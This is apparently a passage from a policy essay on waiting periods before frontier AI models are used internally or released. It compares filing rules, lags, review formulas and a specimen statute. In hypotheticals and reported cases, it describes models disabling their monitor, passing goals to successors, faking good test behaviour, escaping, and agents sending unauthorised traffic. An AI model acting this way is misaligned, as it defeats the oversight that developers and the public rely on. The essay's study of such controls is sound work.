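| Heron-1 | 1 March | 11 March | 30 May |
| Heron-2, after more training | 8 March | 18 March | 6 June |
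| Heron-3, with a fault repaired | 12 March | 22 March | 10 June |

On 5 March, testers find that Heron-1 sometimes switches off the program that monitors it. The training run continues, and Heron-2 has the same fault. The developer then trains Heron-3 to leave the monitor alone. Programmers use Egret throughout, so the company's research slows a little but never stops.

With a 10-day wait, staff could start using Heron-1 on 11 March without any repair, because the basic rule sets a minimum wait but doesn't require good results. A careful company would skip Heron-1 and wait 11 more days for Heron-3. The extra wait is short because the testers found the fault early. If they had found it near the end of a 90-day wait and the developer had filed a repaired version on 30 May, staff could not have used that version until 28 August. The company would have been strongly tempted to use the faulty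 version, which the rule would have allowed from 30 May.

Wang mentions a possible solution, which is to start the clock from any earlier checkpoint sufficiently similar to the one staff will use. A small repair would then add no delay. However, somebody would have to judge similarity, and a developer could file a half-trained version early and argue that the finished model is similar enough.

If rogue copies of Egret broke into hospital networks on 8 March, the auditor could let the developer use Heron-1 to find and stop them, but staff still couldn't ask it to write the training code for Heron-4.

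### What a filing rule would need to settle

Safety testing is hard to separate from use. One way to test for a dangerous ability is to ask the model to speed up a training program. If it succeeds, the company has both a measurement and a faster training program. A rule could require testers to keep such results from the research teams, but the testers would still remember them.

The exemption for training has a similar weakness. During reinforcement learning, a developer could give the model tasks whose answers the company needs anyway. Heron-1, for example, might solve real engineering problems during the delay while the work counted as training.

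A hash can prove that certain weights existed on a certain date, but an auditor needs records of the company's computing to establish which model an engineer used. Someone also has to measure whether a model is "substantially more capable" than the last one. The developer makes the first claim about this, and it benefits from finding that the model isn't.

Ten days is also a short time for new experiments. It includes only six to eight working days, depending on when it starts, whereas METR spent 15 on GPT-5 and the European standard is 20.

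### The nine-month rule

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, describes a much longer wait. Companies could use a model for AI research and development only if it had finished training at least a set number of months earlier, perhaps nine. Unlike Wang's rule, this one would let staff use a new model for accounting or customer service from the first day. It would not require any testing during the wait.

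The AI Futures Project mainly wants to slow the cycle in which AI systems build better AI systems. The rule would also delay when a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. It could improve decisions too, because companies would probably release models to the public before using them for research. Millions of customers would then have months to run into faults before the model could affect the design of the next one.

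The faster models improve, the more effect the rule would have, because a nine-month-old model would be further behind the newest. If progress is slow, the old model is nearly as good, and researchers lose little by using it. The group therefore hopes that people who doubt AI will rapidly improve itself might accept the rule, since they would expect it to be only a small burden on companies.

### How much time a lag would buy

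The AI Futures Project used a model to compare its nine-month rule with limits on the share of computing power that companies may spend on research. In the model, progress under the rule was faster at low capability levels and slower at high ones, where the group thinks extra time matters most.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model of AI progress to test shorter waits. They were responding to Amodei's proposal for a 60- to 90-day wait. They estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and that Anthropic's 14-day version would delay it by 37 days.

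The total delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies again to each new model. It is still modest because researchers keep using the best model they already have, which is only slightly worse. Each day of waiting produced about 2.6 days of delay in the 14-day version and 2.1 days in the 60-day version. At about two days of delay per day of waiting, a nine-month wait would produce a delay of roughly a year and a half, but this is probably an overestimate because the ratio seems to fall as waits get longer.

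Amodei argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would gain less time than that. Their result depends on one model of a process that nobody has yet observed from start to finish. It also measures only how much time a wait would gain, and a company that gained 126 days could use them all for other work.

elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, tentatively rate a cap on research computing as equal to a lag or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because the cap slows research immediately while the lag has longer-term benefits. They also describe a version of the lag that goes by ability instead of age, so that researchers could use any model no more capable than the ones their company had X months ago. A company could then switch straight away to a new model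 that was cheaper or safer but no stronger.

### Checking who used which model

To enforce the nine-month rule, auditors would have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks this is feasible with some practice. Many cases would be hard to classify, though. For example, an engineer might use a new model to repair the company's file storage, which might speed up the next training run.

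Ideally, the group would let companies use new models for testing, monitoring and safety research, but it would drop these exceptions if they made the rule too complicated or easy to evade. To discourage companies from disguising ordinary research as safety work, it suggests requiring them to devote a minimum share of their computing power, for example 25 per cent, to safety work and to publish nearly all the code and results. Competitors could then use any ordinary research published this way.

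*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes the records an auditor would need. Each company would log everything it runs on its chips. For internal use of a model, the log would record which model ran, when it ran and which research jobs it started. The log could show, for example, that someone had used Heron-1 to launch a training experiment on 4 March.

They wrote this mainly to check how companies divide their computing power, and they admit that capabilities research is hard to define precisely. They doubt the basic system could withstand companies trying hard to cheat, but estimate that extra measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent. An error of that size might be tolerable under a cap, where it means slightly too much research. It could be worse under a lag, because a few hours with a much stronger model might produce an important idea.

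A fixed lag also doesn't change when staff find evidence that a model is dangerous. The AI Futures Project writes that if staff catch a model trying to pass its own goals to its successor, the company should stop using that model until it has a good remedy. A fixed lag would still allow the model's use in research once it was old enough. For the long term, the group prefers a limit on each company's total risk, as estimated by outside assessors. It concedes that this rule would take longer to prepare and that a hostile government could abuse it more easily, since assessors' judgments are harder to check than a date.

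### The case against delaying only the public release

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that delaying a model's public release may do harm if nothing slows the work inside the company. Staff might use one model to build a more powerful successor. If the first model has acquired bad goals, it may pass them on. A government that examines the successor before its release would then face a system that may be able to hide its goals and a company with a strong incentive to sell it. It would have been better to intervene before the first model began doing research, because delaying its public release would not have stopped the company from using it to build the successor.

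Meanwhile, people outside the company know less about what AI can do. The gap between internal and public models grows, and the few people with access to the best models gain power over everyone else. Outside researchers can't study the newest models or use them for safety work. Sharing a model with selected partners preserves some of the benefits of public release, but AI Futures Notes guesses that it loses most of them.

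Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, estimates from a METR chart that between late February and late September 2026, the best model available to most Anthropic employees was on average about 5 points ahead of the best public model on a capability index. The average is 5.4 points after accounting for the weeks when Fable was offline. Index points don't translate directly into months, so the estimate shows that a gap existed but not how long outsiders had to wait for the same capability.

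The most serious objection is that public access to a powerful model could help criminals break into computer systems or terrorists make a biological weapon, and a delay gives defenders a head start. AI Futures Notes accepts that delaying release probably reduces this danger in the short term. It considers the effect over one to five years unclear, because gradual releases let society learn about each new danger and let more defenders use the same tools. A developer that held models back and then released a much stronger one might catch everyone unprepared.

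The reply is more convincing for hacking than for biology. Defenders can use a model to find and repair their own software flaws, but they have no similarly quick defense against a new disease. AI Futures Notes agrees that attackers probably have a greater advantage in biology, but adds that a public model can refuse dangerous biological requests without hindering defenders much. It also judged in mid-2026 that models like Mythos posed little risk of a catastrophe. That judgment may be out of date, because in August 2026 OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the company's Critical threshold for cyber capability.

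Another reply to the argument is that a company could keep a model from the public until it is safe. According to AI Futures Notes, this probably would not work for a model capable of seizing power, because such a model might fake good behaviour in tests, influence the debate about its release or escape. Competitive pressure would also push the company to release it.

According to AI Futures Notes, the biggest downside of public release may be that it speeds up AI research elsewhere, because other developers can use a public model in their own work or train their models on its answers. The author guesses that the benefits still outweigh this downside, and suggests safeguards that block the model's use for frontier AI research. The author grants that delaying public release might be a political step towards delaying internal use, and is far from confident that release delays do more harm than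 good overall.

None of this counts against Wang's rule or the nine-month rule, since both restrict what happens inside the company. Brinton would close the gap by letting companies use only publicly released models for their internal research. Whether a model has been released is much easier to check than its age or ability. But a developer that badly wanted to use a model for research would have another reason to release it, even if it was too useful to criminals, and an open-weight developer could not undo the release.

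### What companies require before staff use

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use. The company conducts the review itself and has announced no minimum wait, so the review could take an afternoon or a month. During the research stage, a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Once staff are using a model, the company monitors its behaviour closely.

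Some AI developers have recently given outside evaluators closer access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors. The protocols include a secure on-site workspace and discussions with employees. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Such evaluators could keep the register of fingerprints for Wang's rule and check it against the company's computing records.

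Anthropic has pledged to wait at least 14 days before using a new model for research on more capable models, but staff can use it for other work during that time. The company publishes a model's system card at release, so the public can read about earlier internal tests only after staff have already used the model.

On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Johnson (2026) adds in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei could extend the six-week delay if safety and security progress is unsatisfactory by January. Anthropic could therefore be using a finished model in its research after two weeks while the public waited much longer, which is the situation AI Futures Notes warns about. However,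 Anthropic also postponed training its next model, which should slow the gap's growth.

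## Choosing the trigger, length, required work and exit

A legislature that wants to delay AI deployments has to choose what starts the delay, how long it lasts, what work it requires and how it ends. The table compares these four features across the main delays described so far. It also shows whether anyone can undo the act afterwards and how good the evidence is that the delay improves decisions.

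| Delay | Trigger | Length | Required work | If time runs out | Can anyone undo the act? | Evidence of better decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doorstep sale (US) | Sale and notice of rights | 3 business days | None | Sale stands | Usually | Weak; few buyers cancel |
| Handgun purchase | Purchase or application | 3 to 14 days | Often none | Buyer collects the gun | No | Moderate for suicide, weak for homicide |
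| New share offering | Filing | 20 days, usually longer | Disclosure | Sale may begin | Partly | Nobody has measured it |
| Executive's trading plan | Adoption of the plan | 90 to 120 days | Usually a quarterly report | Trading may begin | Rarely | Mixed |
| Market-wide trading halt | Fall of 7% or 13% | 15 minutes | None | Trading resumes | Rarely | Mixed |
| New drug (US) | Application | No minimum; target of 6 or 10 months | Review of trial results | Drug stays off the market | Partly | Deadlines may do harm; no test of a minimum |
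| Major weapon (US) | Plan for full production | Until the report is complete | Field tests | Full production stays blocked | Partly | Tests find faults; effect on decisions unclear |
| Arms export (US) | Notice to Congress | 15 or 30 days | None | Sale goes ahead | Until delivery | Congress has never blocked a sale this way |
| Anthropic's pledge | End of training | 14 days | None stated | Research use may begin | Partly | None yet |
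| Wang's proposal | Filing of a checkpoint's hash | 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 | Safety testing | Staff use may begin | Partly | None yet |

The best evidence on mandatory delays comes from handgun sales. Drugs and weapons are more like AI models, but the rules for them set no minimum time. The table has no proven example of a fixed minimum wait combined with required tests, so anyone choosing a length for AI has to base it on reasoning.

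### How long a review is worth

Suppose a new model has a serious error with probability p. If reviewers find the error before release, they avert a loss of L. Each day of delay costs c. Reviewers usually find the obvious faults first, so let the chance that d days of review find an existing error be 1 − exp(−d/τ). The number τ (tau) measures how slow the search is: reviewers have a 63 per cent chance of finding the error within τ days and an 86 per cent chance within twice that time. The expected net benefit of the review is

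pL(1 − exp(−d/τ)) − cd.

Another day is worth having until its benefit, (pL/τ) exp(−d/τ), falls to c. Solving for d gives the best delay:

d* = τ ln(pL/(cτ)).

This holds only if pL is greater than cτ. Otherwise even the first day of delay does more harm than good, and the best delay is zero.

The next table uses τ = 10 days, p = 2 per cent and c = $20 million. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for AI models.

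| Loss averted (L) | Best delay | Chance of finding an existing error |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion or less | None | – |
| $20 billion | 7 days | 50% |
| $200 billion | 30 days | 95% |
| $2 trillion | 53 days | 99.5% |

A tenfold rise in the loss adds only 23 days to the best delay, because extra time has diminishing returns. Waiting 30 days when L is really $20 billion wastes about $280 million compared with the best delay, whereas waiting 7 days when L is really $200 billion loses about $1.3 billion on average. With these inputs, a legislature that can't tell which case it faces should lean towards the longer delay.

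Adding testers could shorten the wait. If they halved τ to 5 days, the best delay in the $200 billion case would fall from 30 days to 18, and the chance of finding the error would rise slightly.

Software engineers have used much the same formula since about 1980. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (Awasthi and Chaudhary, 2009) describes how Goel and Okumoto calculated when a company should stop testing a program and release it. Their formula also contains a logarithm and gives a testing time of zero if testing or delay costs too much.

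Awasthi and Chaudhary describe another curve, from Ohba, in which some faults depend on others and testers find few of them at first. An AI review might follow that curve if evaluators need several days to build their experiments. If the average time to find an error is still 10 days and L is $20 billion, the best delay is about 11 days. A three-day delay loses about $11 million on average, so a token delay can be worse than either not waiting or waiting longer.

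The formula leaves out false alarms. If reviewers wrongly flagged one safe model in ten, and each mistake cost $500 million in needless repairs and lost sales, the review would cost another $49 million on average. That would use up most of its $61 million net benefit in the seven-day case. The cost c should also include users' losses from waiting, such as those of a hospital that could have repaired its software sooner. If users lost $20 million a day on top of the company's $20 million, no delay would be justified in the $20 billion case.

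The formula also assumes that the developer acts on what reviewers find. For a hosted model, L should exclude any harm that the developer could still prevent by withdrawing the model after release. A developer can prevent much less harm this way after publishing a model's weights, so L is larger and the best delay is longer.

In this formula, a delay without testing has no value. If nobody tests the model, the chance of finding an error stays at zero however long the delay lasts, and each day still subtracts c from the delay's value. The formula leaves out tempers cooling and objections from outsiders. Either might be worth something, but supporters of a delay without testing would have to show how much.

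### Time to build and time to check

A regulator would need to replace those invented numbers with real records. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers publish two durations for each new generation of frontier model. Time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. Time to check is how long an independent team with full access takes to finish a review. Someone outside the company decides beforehand what the review covers.

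Suppose a company builds one model in 120 days and outsiders check it in 30. The company builds the next in 60 days, but outsiders take 80 days to check it. If the company starts training a third model at once, that model is ready before anyone has finished checking the second. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this build-up of unresolved questions "review debt".

They don't think any ratio between the two numbers marks a model as safe, because a review's length doesn't determine its quality. Instead, the developer would publish a rule in advance listing what it must finish before it can take the next major step with a model. The list could include named tests, a review of serious incidents, and a written answer that resolves or openly accepts each known uncertainty.

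OpenAI's troubles in the summer of 2026 show why a rule requiring a review of serious incidents might work better than a fixed wait. Engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. A 30-day wait that began in May would have ended before the audit. A required review could have delayed the next step for longer, but only if somebody had classed the traffic as serious in May.

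A company could manipulate both numbers. It could start timing the build late, or define the review so narrowly that it always finishes on time. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want an outside supervisor to do the timing, measure each stage of training separately and save the raw timestamps. Until such a supervisor exists, they propose that developers publish the numbers themselves, which they think would reveal little to competitors. That seems slightly optimistic, since build time shows rivals how fast a company can train a model. Nobody has tried the scheme, and three of the four people proposing it disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions.

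A legislature choosing the length of a delay would learn more from the dates on which reviewers found each serious fault than from the total time the check took. It could shorten the delay if reviewers found nearly all the serious faults in the first week, and should probably lengthen it if they were still finding them on the last day.

### Rivals who do not wait

How much a developer or a country risks by waiting alone depends on how far behind its rivals are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the first day a public proprietary model had matched its test score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when the Chinese company Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was still the best open-weight model and was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka counts only public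 models, so the leading companies' advantage may be larger.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in hacking ability between open-weight and frontier models at six to seven months as of October 2026. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK AI Security Institute estimates the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months.

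A 30-day delay before public release is shorter than all of these gaps. If research continues during the wait, the delays also don't accumulate across models, so delaying every release by 30 days shortens the public lead by 30 days in total.

A delay before a company uses its own model for research does accumulate. Gould and Bostock estimated that a 60-day wait would add up to 126 days, which is longer than Kimi's 93-day gap. If only American companies obeyed such a rule, they might lose their whole lead, although rivals that learn from American models would also slow down somewhat.

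Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. This is a good argument against relying on one country to slow AI development, but a much weaker one against a month of testing, because testing can be useful without taking years.

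A release delay could still hurt defenders. The UK's AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed systems before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. If open models arrived on schedule, a 30-day wait that kept a closed model from defenders would use up a quarter of a four-month gap. Letting selected defenders use the model during the wait would avoid much of that loss.

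*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) was an early proposal to deal with rivalry by having developers pause together. A developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities should stop developing and deploying it, and other developers should then pause work on similar models. They would resume only after someone had analysed the danger and put safeguards in place. Alaga and Schuett suggest setting the threshold for resuming higher than the one for pausing, so that a model that barely passes a second test doesn't go straight back into training.

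They describe four ways to organise this: public pressure, a contract among developers, a shared auditor and a law. They think the shared auditor comes closest to being both useful and achievable. A contract between competitors might break antitrust law, and a developer could ignore it and pay the penalty. With several auditors, a company that had fallen behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up.

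Coordinated pausing starts only after somebody has found a danger, so it would work best alongside a minimum review for every covered model.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that binding stops take effect only once enough developers have signed up, as many treaties do. That would protect the first company to sign, but the slowest to agree could hold up the whole arrangement. Open-weight developers may also stay outside it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary framework so far doesn't cover open-source models.

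Going first may cost less than companies fear. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading after it announced its 14-day wait and its training delay. But one morning's share price is weak evidence, and investors might react differently to a 90-day wait.

### When waiting becomes a ritual

A two-week delay can pass without anyone doing anything useful. Häggström thinks Anthropic's pledge slows things far too little, and compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Requiring work during the delay isn't complete protection either, and Rosenbacke and colleagues point to research on organisations that adopt procedures to look respectable and then ignore them in practice. They expect most AI developers to respond to their proposals with fluent statements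 that outsiders can't check.

They suggest counting how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. They also want evidence that a person with the power to stop a model has used that power or tested it in front of observers. A regulator could go further by planting a known fault in a practice model and timing how long reviewers take to find it. Missing the fault would show that the review wasn't working, while the time taken to find it would help to estimate τ.

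*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes what a company could do when an outside review finds that it has not followed its own safety policy. It could delay nothing, delay certain actions until it complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies in every area. Even the paper's most thorough package delays those actions only until the company complies in key areas. This seems sensible, because staff who see a release held up over a missing signature may start to treat the whole review as paperwork.

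Homewood and colleagues cite research showing that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, so even a routine review may help. But a company can comply fully with a safety policy that is too weak, so a reviewer should test the model as well as check the paperwork.

### The days before the clock starts

A delay can move the rush to an earlier date. If the delay starts when a developer files its safety case, staff may rush to file an incomplete one and write the missing parts during the wait. If it starts at the end of training, as in Anthropic's pledge, the developer decides when training has ended. The developer could call a model finished, let the 14 days pass and describe any later training as minor.

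The trigger should therefore be an event that someone outside the company can confirm, such as the filing of a hash, as in Wang's proposal. An evaluator could also confirm that the safety case is complete and that its own access to the model works, because a delay is of little use if testers spend the first week unable to use the model. This gives the evaluator some power to stall, so the rule should require it to respond quickly and list anything missing.

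Part of the pressure comes from promises to customers. Alaga and Schuett repeat earlier advice that developers should avoid promising particular release dates and should plan other uses for their computers in case of a pause. Annual reviews, which Homewood and colleagues recommend in their more ambitious packages, would also move some checking away from the launch, so a reviewer who inspected a company's security in March wouldn't need to start from scratch when a model is ready for review in June.

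### Waivers and urgent fixes

A rule without a waiver could do serious harm in an emergency, but companies will ask for waivers whenever waiting is expensive. Rosenbacke and colleagues address the reverse problem of how to let someone stop a model quickly without giving them that power indefinitely. They propose a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend, a fast appeal, and a published name and reason for every override. An emergency waiver like Wang's could follow the same pattern. It would last a few days, and the person who granted it could not renew it. Publishing the number of waivers beside the number of ordinary clearances would show when waivers had become routine.

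Security fixes need separate treatment because attackers can learn from them. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 per release. If a developer had to publish a fix and then wait four weeks before installing it, attackers would have four weeks to use the flaw. The comparison isn't exact, since outsiders can read Firefox's code but can't see the safeguards around a hosted model. Still, developers should report unrepaired flaws confidentially and install urgent repairs at once.

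Many urgent repairs don't change the model's weights. A developer can switch the model off, restore an earlier version, block a type of request or close a hole in a sandbox, and none of these needs a delay. Retraining can fix one fault and introduce another, so a retrained model should get at least a short review unless the emergency is so serious that waiting would be worse. The exemption for urgent repairs should exclude anything that gives the model new abilities or permissions, or developers will describe upgrades as security fixes.

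### A specimen gate

The rule below requires the delay before wider use inside the company, since a delay that starts at public release can come too late. Its minimum of 20 business days is about four weeks, which is the European standard for most evaluations and close to the period in the $200 billion example. The rule sets 40 business days, or about eight weeks, for published weights because nobody can recall them. A real statute would also need penalties and fuller definitions.

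1. This rule covers any model that a developer trains, uses or offers in this country if it scores substantially higher on the regulator's tests of dangerous abilities than the last model the developer cleared, or than a fixed reference model from 2026.
2. Until a covered model clears the gate, the developer may use it only for safety testing and may continue training it. The developer may not use it for other staff work or for research on other models, give customers access or publish its weights.
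3. The clock starts when an external evaluator confirms in writing that it has the checkpoint's hash, working access, a complete safety case and an agreed test plan. Within three business days of the filing, the evaluator must either confirm this or list what is missing.
4. The wait lasts at least 20 business days. A developer that intends to publish the weights must wait at least 40.
5. During the wait, the evaluator carries out the test plan, and each reviewer writes down any findings before the group discusses a decision. The developer answers every serious finding in writing and reviews every serious incident involving the model.
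6. The gate opens when the minimum time has passed, the evaluator has finished the plan and the regulator agrees that the developer has repaired or contained every serious fault. A named director of the company must then sign the decision to proceed.
7. The regulator must decide within ten business days of the end of the minimum wait or of receiving the evaluator's report, whichever is later. If it is late, the model stays in testing, and the developer may ask a court to order a decision.
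8. If the developer changes the weights, the clock restarts. If the evaluator agrees that the change only repairs a fault, it repeats the affected tests instead, and the developer waits at least five more business days.
9. A developer may at any time switch a model off, restore a version that has already cleared the gate or tighten safeguards, provided that the change adds no abilities or permissions. It must tell the evaluator within 24 hours.
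10. In an emergency, the regulator may let named people use one checkpoint against one specific threat for up to seven days. Only an independent panel may extend this. The regulator reports each waiver publicly at once, and publishes the names and reasons as soon as it can do so safely.
11. Each year the regulator publishes every covered model's time to build and time to check, the day of the review on which each serious fault came to light, the number of decisions that changed and the number of waivers.
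12. This rule expires after three years unless the legislature renews it after examining those records.
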